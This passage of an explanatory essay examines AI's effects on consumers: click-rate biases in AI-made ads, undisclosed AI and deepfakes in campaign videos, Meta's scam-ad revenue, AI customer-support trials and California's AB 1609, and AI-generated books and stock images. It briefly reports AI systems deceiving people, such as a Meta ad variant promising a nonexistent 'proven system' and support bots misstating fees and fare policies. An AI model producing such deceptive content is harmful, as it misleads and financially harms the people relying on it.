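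Click rates from live campaigns can also mislead, because the platform learns who clicks on each ad and shows it to more people like them. Suppose 30-year-olds click on a human-made ad and an AI-made ad 0.5% of the time each, and 60-year-olds click on each 1% of the time. If the platform shows the human-made ad mostly to the younger group and the AI-made ad mostly to the older group, the AI-made ad will have nearly twice the click rate, even though neither ad is better. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which ran 2,000 ads in 400 campaigns, therefore describes its estimates as conditional on the platform's algorithm.

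There is less evidence on purchases. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer tested AI-written product titles in its Google ads. There were no statistically significant changes in sales, the share of people who bought, or the value of their baskets.

Even a purchase doesn't show that the viewer benefited. An ad helps someone if it leads them to a product that suits them better than what they would have bought otherwise, and none of these studies measured that. In Horwitz's test, for example, the original ad only asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return on their money. One of Meta's AI variants opened with "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady income from a "proven system" that did not exist. That variant might well have attracted more clicks than the original, but it would have been worse for everyone who believed it.

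### Disclosure and the 2026 midterms

People respond less to an ad when they know that AI made it. In the study on Google's network, disclosing AI use cut clicks by 31%. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that people preferred AI ads to human ones 59.1% of the time, but this preference fell by 21.2 percentage points when people correctly recognised the ads as AI-made.

Advertisers therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and in politics this may deceive voters. Fortune reported that by 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos for the American midterm elections made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, which does little harm. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue.

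Since 2018 Facebook has required American political advertisers to prove their identity, and users can see who paid for an ad. This makes advertisers easier to hold responsible, but it doesn't show viewers when a candidate's words in an ad are fabricated. Labelling every use of AI wouldn't help much if voters learned to ignore the labels, so a rule aimed at fabricated speech and events would probably do more.

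### Scam ads on Meta

Internal Meta documents, which Reuters reported on in November and December 2025, are the most serious evidence that a platform tolerated bad ads. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. In another document, it estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

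Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. Reports can also fall when people give up reporting, and according to a 2023 document, Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

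According to other documents, Meta banned suspected advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, so one with a 90% chance of being a fraud could stay. From 2024, Meta charged the suspects it didn't ban more in its ad auctions. Stone said the aim was to make them less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly.

A surcharge on suspected scammers discourages the less profitable scams and leaves the ones that take the most money from people. Suppose a suspected scammer must pay 6 cents to show an ad that would cost an honest advertiser 3 cents. A scam that makes 5 cents per showing drops out, while one that makes 10 cents stays.

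According to a February 2025 document, Meta's team vetting advertisers could not take action costing more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit. Checking every advertiser's identity would have cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary.

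These documents support the claim about incentives better than most of the evidence on enshittification, because they show managers comparing the harm with the revenue. But the articles rely on a selection of documents, and Meta says the selection gives a distorted view.

### What AI contributed to the scams

AI helps scammers make ads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes repeated use of AI-made or altered content that makes public figures appear to have profited from an investment. Consultants hired by Meta found that dishonest advertisers in China used AI to forge documents in case Meta tried to verify them.

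Targeting also contributes. Meta's recommender system shows people ads like those they have clicked on, so someone who clicks on one scam is likely to see more. It would have the same effect if humans had made every ad. Scam ads were already a problem before generative AI became widely available. Australia's consumer regulator took Meta to court over cryptocurrency scam ads in March 2022, according to The Next Web (2026). No one has published a figure for how much of the later growth in scam ads is due to AI.

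Meta also depends on AI to find scams among billions of ads, and Taiwan has built its own AI system to scan them. Better detection would help, but managers chose the 95% threshold and the revenue limit. Lowering the threshold would have removed more scams with the same software, but it would have banned more honest advertisers.

### What regulators have done

Taiwan made Meta verify all its advertisers in the country and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. The government says investment scam ads then fell by 96%. Other measures probably helped, since verification produced an immediate drop of up to 29% in Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often.

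In the United States, the Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and California's Santa Clara County followed in May 2026. One of the county's outside lawyers said that Meta "actively participates in creating" scam ads through its AI tools (BLB&G, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over scam ads. Its complaint alleges that Meta helped design and target them (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

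Courts have not settled how responsible Meta is for what its AI tools produce. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over the tools, but did so because federal securities law barred the claims.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers and making it easier to report scams in bulk. Meta rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year (ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026)). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta. The maximum fine is 6% of Meta's worldwide revenue, which would be more than $12 billion on 2025 figures. In internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties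 of up to $1 billion, much less than it was earning from the ads.

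## Customer support handled by AI

Some companies give AI to their human agents, who see its suggested replies and decide what to send. Others use AI bots that deal with customers directly, usually to save on staff. Most complaints are about these bots, while much of the best evidence that AI improves support comes from tools for agents. Good results with those tools don't show that the bots work, because an agent can discard a bad suggestion before the customer sees it.

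### Counting customers who give up

Companies that judge a support bot by containment, the share of conversations that never reach a paid employee, can mistake a bad bot for a good one. Suppose a company tries two chatbots on 1,000 customers each:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers the chatbot helps | 500 | 580 |
| Customers who give up | 200 | 20 |
| Customers who reach a person and get help | 300 | 400 |
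| Containment | 70% | 60% |
| Staff cost at $6 per customer | $1,800 | $2,400 |

With chatbot B, 980 customers get help, compared with 800 with A. But A has higher containment and saves $600 on staff, so a company that looks only at those two figures will choose A.

Whether A is also more profitable depends on what the 180 extra customers do after they give up. A saves the company about $3.33 for each of them. If one in ten leaves, and each one who leaves would have brought in $200 of future profit, the company loses an average of $20 for each of the 180, and A is less profitable. If they are locked in and only one in a hundred leaves, the average loss is $2 and A is still more profitable. The company gains even more if some of them were asking for refunds.

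How companies pay for bots also affects these incentives. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, a large seller of support software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes it cheaper for Zendesk's clients to pass a customer to a person, but gives Zendesk a reason to prefer bots that don't pass customers on.

### Alibaba's trial of AI acting alone

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 field experiment with AI that deals with customers directly on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, which employs one of the researchers. The AI used a language model to work out what a customer wanted, choose the next step and carry it out. It handled only standardised problems. A human worker supervised each AI chat and could take over at any time, and monitoring software alerted the worker if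 the AI got stuck or the customer seemed annoyed.

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI while handling their other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without it. The researchers used 680,676 chats to compare how the two groups' results changed from the first two weeks of the month to the last 17 days.

| Chats | Share of all chats | Change in duration | Change in rating (out of 5) |
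|---|---|---|---|
| Open to AI | 5.8% | −16.8% | −0.412 |
| Closed to AI | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.091 |
| All | 100% | −3.2% | +0.055 (not significant) |

The overall effect on ratings was near zero because so few chats were open to AI. Weighting the two effects by the number of chats gives 0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091, or about +0.06, close to the study's own overall estimate. If both effects stayed the same, the overall effect would turn negative once more than about 18% of chats were open to AI.

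Ratings for the remaining chats probably rose because workers could give them more attention. Workers who supervised the AI switched away from these chats less often and for less time. Pay may also have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus on chats closed to AI, while their pay for the others seems to have depended only on how many they completed.

Repeat contacts about the same problem within a week did not change significantly in either type of chat. For chats open to AI, this result is less certain than the fall in ratings. The main estimate was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but the rise was significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day. Human agents often failed to solve problems too, and 43% of all chats in the study led to another contact within a week.

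### What happened once customers were frustrated

The researchers also compared 11,069 chats that the AI began with similar chats that people handled from start to finish:

| How the AI chat went | Share | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished it alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | No significant change |
| Software flagged a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
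| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |

Human agents could usually rescue a chat when the AI had met a problem it couldn't solve, although the customer had to wait longer. They did much worse when they took over after the software had detected frustration. In those chats they sent about nine messages on average, compared with ten in the other chats they took over, and did less to find out what was wrong or offer a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents saw little hope of putting things right. These handovers also tended to come late in the chat, after the customer had spent time arguing with the AI.

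The figure for frustrated customers probably overstates the harm done by AI. Workers were chosen at random to have the system, but customers did not get angry at random, and some would have been angry with a human agent too. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, the worker and the problem, but these can't fully account for a customer's mood.

That objection doesn't explain the low ratings for chats the AI finished alone. These were presumably among the easier cases, and customers were no more likely to contact support again, yet their ratings were 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's communication style. Some customers may also have given up, which the data on repeat contacts would not show.

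Alibaba developed this system in May 2024, and language models have become far more capable since. A current system would probably handle many more types of problem and get stuck less often. It might still get lower ratings than a person if customers dislike how it talks to them.

### AI that helps a human agent

Alibaba had already tested an assistant for its human agents in January and February 2024. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and agents could send these suggestions unchanged, edit them or ignore them. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job.

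Agents with access to the AI assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Their ratings rose by 0.042 points. These averages are small partly because agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. For agents who used the assistant because they were given access, the researchers estimate that using it in every chat instead of none would raise ratings by 0.184 points.

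Repeat contacts within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what an agent could offer stayed the same throughout the trial. If the rules don't allow a refund, the customer won't get one, even when an assistant helps the agent explain this quickly and politely.

The effects also varied with agents' ratings before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.812 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.283 points, and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points.

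The true effects on ratings may be smaller. Agents with the worst ratings one month tend to do better the next, partly by chance, and the best tend to do worse. Comparing agents who have the assistant with similar agents who don't should correct for this. But in the bottom fifth, ratings for agents with the assistant rose by 0.797 points in total, slightly less than the assistant's estimated effect. Both figures can be right only if similar agents without it didn't improve at all, which would be surprising.

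Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the best agents worked. Taobao agents handle several chats at once, and there is some evidence that top agents who used the assistant spent more time away from each customer, often to start helping another. They replied more slowly in the later stages of a chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found a similar pattern among 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, working for a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

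The AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% among less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often. The quality of conversations fell slightly among the most skilled agents.

Support sped up far more at the software company than at Alibaba, but Alibaba's customers gave higher ratings. The type of work may explain the difference in speed. The software company's chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing technical faults, so good suggestions could save a lot of time. Chats on Alibaba's Taobao took less than eight minutes and followed standard procedures.

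Both studies are evidence against the general claim that AI makes support worse, at least when it advises a human agent. They also suggest that companies should let their best agents work without it. Alibaba, however, rolled out the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended.

### Surveys and complaints

The trials cover two companies. Surveys give a wider view, although most come from businesses with something to sell. Gartner (2026), which sells advice and conference tickets to support managers, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87% said it was essential to be able to reach a person. These answers are compatible, because someone who is happy for a bot to track a parcel may still want a person if the parcel goes missing.

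Customers were also about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT for a support problem as to use the company's own chatbot, according to a second release from Gartner (2026). So people don't seem to object to AI help in general. They may prefer ChatGPT because it is more capable, or because they don't suspect it of trying to avoid paying a refund. But it can't look up an order or issue a refund, so they still need the company for many problems. If outside tools answer more of the easy questions, companies will get harder questions on average, and satisfaction with support could fall even if the support hasn't changed.

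Use of companies' own chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022, so wider use of them is less likely to explain any general decline in customer support since then. However, existing bots could have got worse, and customers may not count an AI voice on the phone as a chatbot.

Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. It reported in October 2025 that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. But support is an unusually hard test, since a bot that correctly refuses a refund may seem useless to the person who asked for it. Judging AI support would require comparing it with human support for the same problems, and the figure doesn't include that comparison.

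The China Consumers Association reported a "notable increase" in complaints about AI customer service and other AI tools in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026), but the article gives no count. Total consumer complaints fell by about 1%, to 985,928, so some complaints about bots may have replaced complaints about people.

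Individual cases show how serious a failure can be. In June, a faulty smart lock shut a woman and her family, including a six-month-old baby, out of their home. The manufacturer's hotline offered only an AI voice and no way to reach a person. After about 50 minutes, she paid for a locksmith. In another case, an AI agent told a customer the price of a used car included the transfer fee. After he put down a deposit, a salesperson asked him for another 1,000 yuan ($148).

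The association argues that what a company's AI tells customers is part of the company's service. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Rulings like this give companies a financial reason to stop bots from inventing policies, but they don't help customers who can't get an answer from a bot.

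### Companies that changed course

In February 2024, the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 support agents. It reported that in its first month the assistant had handled two-thirds of support chats, customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to increase its profit by $40 million that year.

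In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the AI assistant. Later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

Siemiatkowski's admission is good evidence that cost led Klarna to accept worse support, because he had no obvious reason to invent it. It doesn't show how much worse the support became. The early figures on satisfaction and repeat enquiries came from Klarna itself, while it was promoting its use of AI to investors.

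Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime to deal with them. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, saying it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors.

Companies rarely admit such mistakes, so these examples attract attention, but they don't show how often AI support fails. More broadly, Gartner found that support departments had spent a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets on AI, but only 24% of their leaders could demonstrate positive financial returns. Gartner benefits if managers think they need advice, but its findings suggest that many companies have adopted AI hoping for savings they have not yet made.

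### Doctorow's argument about captive customers

In December 2026 Cory Doctorow extended his account of why products get worse to customer support. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, makes three main claims:

1. Most large companies use customer service to wear customers down, not to help them.
2. Bad service saves money only when customers can't easily leave. Such a company has "hostages, not customers".
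3. With few exceptions, a company that replaces a person with AI doesn't care whether the work is good.

Doctorow argues that companies wear customers down, and cites familiar experiences such as phone lines that always have an "unusually high call volume" and agents who have no power to help. But a company that just spends too little on support would produce the same experiences. Such a company would still solve a problem if it could do so cheaply, whereas one that wants customers to give up would not. One way to tell them apart is to compare how the same bot handles different requests. If it can sell an upgrade in two minutes but repeatedly fails to process a cancellation, incompetence is a poor explanation.

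The chatbot example fits the claim about captive customers, because the worse bot was more profitable only when few people could leave. Klarna is a partial exception, because it let its service get worse even though shoppers can usually pay some other way. Its reversal fits Doctorow's argument better, so competition may correct a bad decision about support without preventing it.

Alibaba's trial is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies use AI only where they don't care about quality. The company limited the AI to about 6% of chats, had a human supervise each one, built software to detect frustration and measured the results. But it extended the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, even though ratings were lower in AI chats. It may have decided to do so before it had the results, or have thought the faster service was worth the lower ratings.

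Replacing people with AI shows only that a company values the savings more than any quality it expects to lose. If AI support costs a tenth as much and is nearly as good, a company that cares about its customers might still choose it, especially if it spends some of the savings on lower prices or staff for difficult cases. Doctorow also writes that nobody has ever been pleased to find that a company had an AI chatbot, but half of the customers in Gartner's survey said AI made things easier.

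### California's Right to Human Customer Service Act

Doctorow was writing about a California law, AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue in the United States from passing off a chatbot as a person, and requires them to tell customers that it is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), also requires these companies to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day, so someone who asks for help on Monday morning may have to wait until Tuesday. Doctorow's summary leaves out the appointment option, which makes the law sound stricter than it is.

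Once a customer has reached an agent, the company must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. These rules apply to conventional phone queues as well as to AI. A company with no phone line doesn't have to open one if customers can promptly reach a person some other way.

The law has large gaps. It exempts credit reporting agencies and hospitals' communications about care and billing. It also exempts phone and water companies for services covered by existing state rules, provided they comply with those rules. These exemptions are narrower than Doctorow's list, which includes internet providers and utilities in general. Whether the law covers a broadband customer like the one who went through five Xfinity bots depends on how far the state's telecommunications rules extend.

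The law also covers only paid services, and appears to exclude those that offer a free version. It would probably not help someone locked out of a free social media account.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each customer who can't reach a person counts as a separate violation. If so, 1,000 cases could cost a company nearly $10 million. A company can defend itself by showing that it used commercially reasonable standards designed to comply with the law.

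Wang and colleagues' results offer some support for letting customers leave a bot early, since human agents did better when they took over before frustration had built up. But the law doesn't give agents more power to solve problems. The trial of Alibaba's assistant suggests that a quick and courteous agent may still be unable to offer what the customer needs.

Labour and business groups had clear interests in the bill. A district of the Communications Workers of America, which represents call-centre workers, sponsored it, and opponents included the California Bankers Association and the technology trade group TechNet, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*. In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would raise costs, stress employees and harm service, because sensitive cases need time (CalChamber (2026)). It also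 objected that the bill covered free services and people only temporarily outside California.

Some objections may have led to changes in the bill. An early version gave companies only five minutes to provide a person (CalMatters' *AB 1609*, 2026) and required a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach one. The final law has neither requirement, and it defines a California customer by account address. The Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill in late August because the bill could apply to services sold to other businesses (*AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots*, 2026). The final law exempts support lines that only businesses use.

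The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the five-minute version as too rigid. Demand for support can rise suddenly, so to meet the limit a company would have to pay for staff who are idle most of the time. If each agent can take six calls an hour, a company needs 17 agents for 100 calls an hour and 67 for 400. The appointment option removes much of this problem because the company can spread the extra calls over the next business day. The law also excuses delays caused by emergencies, technical outages and other unforeseen events.

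Companies may respond by hiring more agents, offering mostly appointments, or fixing the problems that make people call. Other governments are trying similar rules. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that gives customers of large companies the right to speak to a person and sets a three-minute target for answering most calls. New York City's proposed rule against doom loops has not taken effect.

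## AI-generated books, videos, music and posts

A company that installs a support bot can decide how many customers have to deal with it. On a site that accepts uploads, nobody makes that decision about AI-generated content. Anyone can add a book, song or video, and many more people do so now that AI has made it cheap. Critics argue that this harms audiences in five steps:

1. AI lowers the cost of making something publishable, so people publish more.
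2. Most of the additions are weak.
3. The weak items make good ones harder to find.
4. Skilled makers earn less, and some of them stop.
5. Audiences therefore end up with worse things to read, watch and hear.

The first two steps lower average quality, but because of the composition effect, this need not hurt anyone. The argument depends on the third and fourth steps. It also has to account for good things that would not exist without AI.

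### Congestion and lemons

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, turn the third step into mathematics. In their model, someone who buys an item gets

net benefit = *θq* − *p* − *β* ln(1 + *ηD*)

Here *q* is the item's quality, *θ* is how much the buyer cares about quality, *p* is the price and *D* is the amount of AI content on the market. The last term is congestion, meaning the time and annoyance of searching through all that content. *β* measures how much congestion bothers people, and *η* measures how quickly AI content adds to it.

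Suppose a novel is worth $12 to a reader and costs $8, and *η* is 1. Without AI books, the reader gains $4. If *D* rises to 3 and *β* is 2, congestion costs 2 × ln 4, or about $2.77, and the gain falls to $1.23. The reader is worse off unless competition from AI lowers the novel's price by more than $2.77. If *β* is 3, congestion costs $4.16, which is more than the $4 gain, so the reader stops buying.

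In this model, cheaper AI lowers prices and brings in people who could not afford to buy before, but it also increases congestion for everyone. Zhang and Zhang argue that when *β* is above some threshold, the harm from congestion outweighs the benefits, so total welfare falls as AI gets cheaper. They give no formula for the threshold. In their illustrations, welfare rises steadily with the amount of AI content when *β* is 0.5, but further expansion sharply reduces welfare when *β* is 2.5 or more.

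Nobody has measured *β* in a real market. Zhang and Zhang set it to 2 in their main simulation to make welfare rise and then fall, so the simulation is not evidence that real markets do the same. In their baseline comparison, the arrival of AI more than quadruples consumer surplus. The model also assumes that congestion depends only on volume, but a shop that put unread books at the bottom of its search results could have an enormous *D* and very little congestion. *β* therefore largely measures how well a platform sorts what it has.

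An older model leads to a similar conclusion by a different route. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. To apply his model to books, suppose a good novel is worth $10 to readers and a bad one $2, and good writers won't write for less than $7. If 80 out of 100 novels are good and readers can't tell which, they will pay up to the average value, $8.40, and good writers keep writing. If AI adds more than 28 bad novels, the average drops below $7 and the good writers stop, leaving only bad novels.

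Buyers in Akerlof's market can't judge quality even when they look closely, whereas buyers in the congestion model can if they make the effort. Reviews, refunds and honest labels therefore help with lemons, while better ranking helps with congestion. An earlier paper by the same pair, Zhang and Zhang's *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025), adds a reason to expect more lemons. In its model, AI can replace people in making poor content but only assist them in making good content, so cheaper AI cuts the cost of poor content more than that of good content. This assumption was reasonable for early language models but becomes weaker as AI gets better at good work.

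### Ten million e-books

The fullest test of the argument so far is *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), which counts new English-language e-books on Amazon. Amazon has about two-thirds of the world's e-book market. Releases stayed at about 100,000 a month from 2020 until mid-2022, then roughly tripled by late 2025. The travel category grew the most, with 9.1 times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022.

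The researchers drew a random sample of about 331,000 of the ten million e-books released between 2020 and 2025. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so they measured each book's use by its number of reader ratings, adjusted for the extra time older books had had to collect them. In a separate dataset, ratings closely followed sales. The researchers also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through an AI detector made by Pangram.

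The detector flagged almost no AI text in books from before 2023. The share of new books with AI text reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% at times in 2025. The share would have been about the same if all the growth in releases since 2022 had come from AI, which suggests that the detector was roughly right and that AI explains the growth.

Books with AI text attracted 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month, and their average rating was 0.2 stars lower. As the number of these books grew, average usage and star ratings fell, while both stayed about the same for books without AI text.

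However, AI increased the number of modestly used books. Suppose a category grows from 1,000 new books a month to 3,000. The typical book may get fewer readers than before, but the 500th most popular is now more popular than 2,500 others instead of 500, so it may well be better than the old number 500. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern from about 200th place down, but the top 200 books in each category and month were no more popular than before.

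Much of the gap between AI books and others comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of releases by authors whose first book appeared after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of releases by returning authors. Returning authors who had been more successful before 2023 used AI less.

To separate the effect of AI from differences between writers, Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author in eight smaller categories. In 2023, books with AI text in these categories had 89% fewer ratings than other books. Among books by the same author, those with AI text had only about 35% fewer. This smaller gap had narrowed by 2025, apparently because the technology had improved. AI may not explain all of the remaining gap, since authors might use it for the books they care least about.

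### How the estimate of readers' gain moved

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated what the extra books were worth to readers. Their answer has changed a lot in less than a year:

| Version | What it compares | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Book production with and without LLMs, in the long run | +25% to +50% |
| Summary published in May 2026 | Releases in 2023–25 and in 2020–22 | about +5% |
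| May 2026 revision | All 2025 releases and only those without AI text | +7.2% |
| Latest revision | Releases with and without AI books | "only modestly" positive |

The January version had no AI detection, so it estimated the value of all books released in the LLM era. NBER's summary of it, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), reports that readers would have lost 13% from the fall in average quality if the number of books had stayed the same. The extra books turned that loss into a gain of about 5%, or about 10% at the peak rate of release.

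The May revision used a more direct method, calculating what readers would lose if the books with AI text were removed. The estimated loss was 0.44% for 2023, 3.26% for 2024 and 7.23% for 2025. Under other assumptions about how easily one book can replace another, the 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. The abstract of the latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), gives no percentage. The new title replaces "quality" with "usage", which describes a count of ratings more accurately.

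These percentages apply to the value of a year's new e-books. Most readers also read older books, so the gain is a smaller share of the value they get from all their reading.

A more serious limitation is that this kind of model can't show that additional books do harm. It assumes readers can ignore a book without spending any time or effort, so every extra book either adds to surplus or makes almost no difference. The model therefore leaves out the congestion in Zhang and Zhang's formula. If a reader would get $50 a year in surplus from new e-books without AI, a gain of 7.23% is worth $3.62. If the reader values an hour at $10, an extra 22 minutes of searching over the year would cancel that gain. Nobody has measured whether searching on Amazon now takes longer.

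### What happened to other authors

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched 14,419 self-published genre novels released since January 2023 to daily sales records from a large publisher, and ran the full text of each through Pangram's AI detector. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample, but only 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue up to 90 days after release. No book came with a disclosure to buyers about whether it contained AI text.

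The most successful of them earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales in a year, before Amazon's commission. By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of all sales in the sample, up from almost nothing in early 2023.

The study's design partly explains its most striking growth figures. The number of books in the sample grew 38-fold by early 2026, but the sample started empty in January 2023, so it would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters even with a constant rate of release. Revenue per selling book fell by more than half, but some of that fall would have happened anyway because books usually sell less as they age.

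Comparing books over the same period after release avoids this problem. On that measure, revenue per book without AI text was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genre groups. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose by 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that AI caused the losses elsewhere, because AI had spread latest and least in that group. One exception among eight is weak evidence, since fantasy could have become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, even though AI was spreading throughout.

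If AI did cause the fall, it hurt authors first, and readers lose only if authors then write less or worse. That has not happened so far. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors active before LLMs have released more books since 2024, and their output without AI has held steady. An author who earns less per book may publish more to make up for it, at least for a while.

Nor did AI introduce formulaic writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each novel consisted of rare phrases that also appear in a few existing books, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". The share was 41.6% in bestsellers with substantial AI text and 37.2% in bestsellers without any. In novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, it was 19.1%. (The overlap doesn't show that anyone copied a particular book.)

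### Stock images and illustrators

Human makers have lost more ground in images. In December 2022, a large marketplace for stock images, which businesses and journalists use to illustrate their work, began to accept AI-made pictures. Sellers had to label them, and the site banned them in some markets, including those for images with brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the banned markets as a comparison group, in a difference-in-differences design. The newer estimates in Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) are larger for most outcomes:

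| Monthly outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers chose many of the AI pictures despite their labels, so these sales don't depend on deception. Quality, measured by how well a picture's features predict that it will sell, rose slightly even among pictures made without AI, probably because weaker artists left. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument, in which the best makers leave first.

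The effect on variety is less clear. The 2025 version reported that variety rose by 28–35%. The 2026 abstract says that AI images cluster around similar characteristics, which may limit their value, while artists working without AI have moved into niches. In small, specialised markets, production had shifted almost completely to AI.

This marketplace was unusually well protected against slop because it labelled all AI images, had people check submissions for technical quality and originality, and charged buyers the same price for every image. The figures may also overstate the decline in human work if artists moved from markets that allowed AI images to those that banned them, since this would make the comparison group grow. Buyers are also choosing images for other people, and a cheap picture that suits an editor may irritate the person who reads the article.

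Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) report in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that illustrators who did not take up AI also posted significantly less on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, after a popular image generator appeared. Posting fell more among those who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs many pictures in a consistent style. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often. Unlike the evidence on books, the evidence from these two image markets supports step four, though neither study shows that audiences were worse off as a result.

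### Better-written petitions that did no better

AI can also change the work of people who would have written something anyway. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States, Britain and Canada with Australia, which got full access to the tool 11 weeks later. During those weeks, AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the first three countries.

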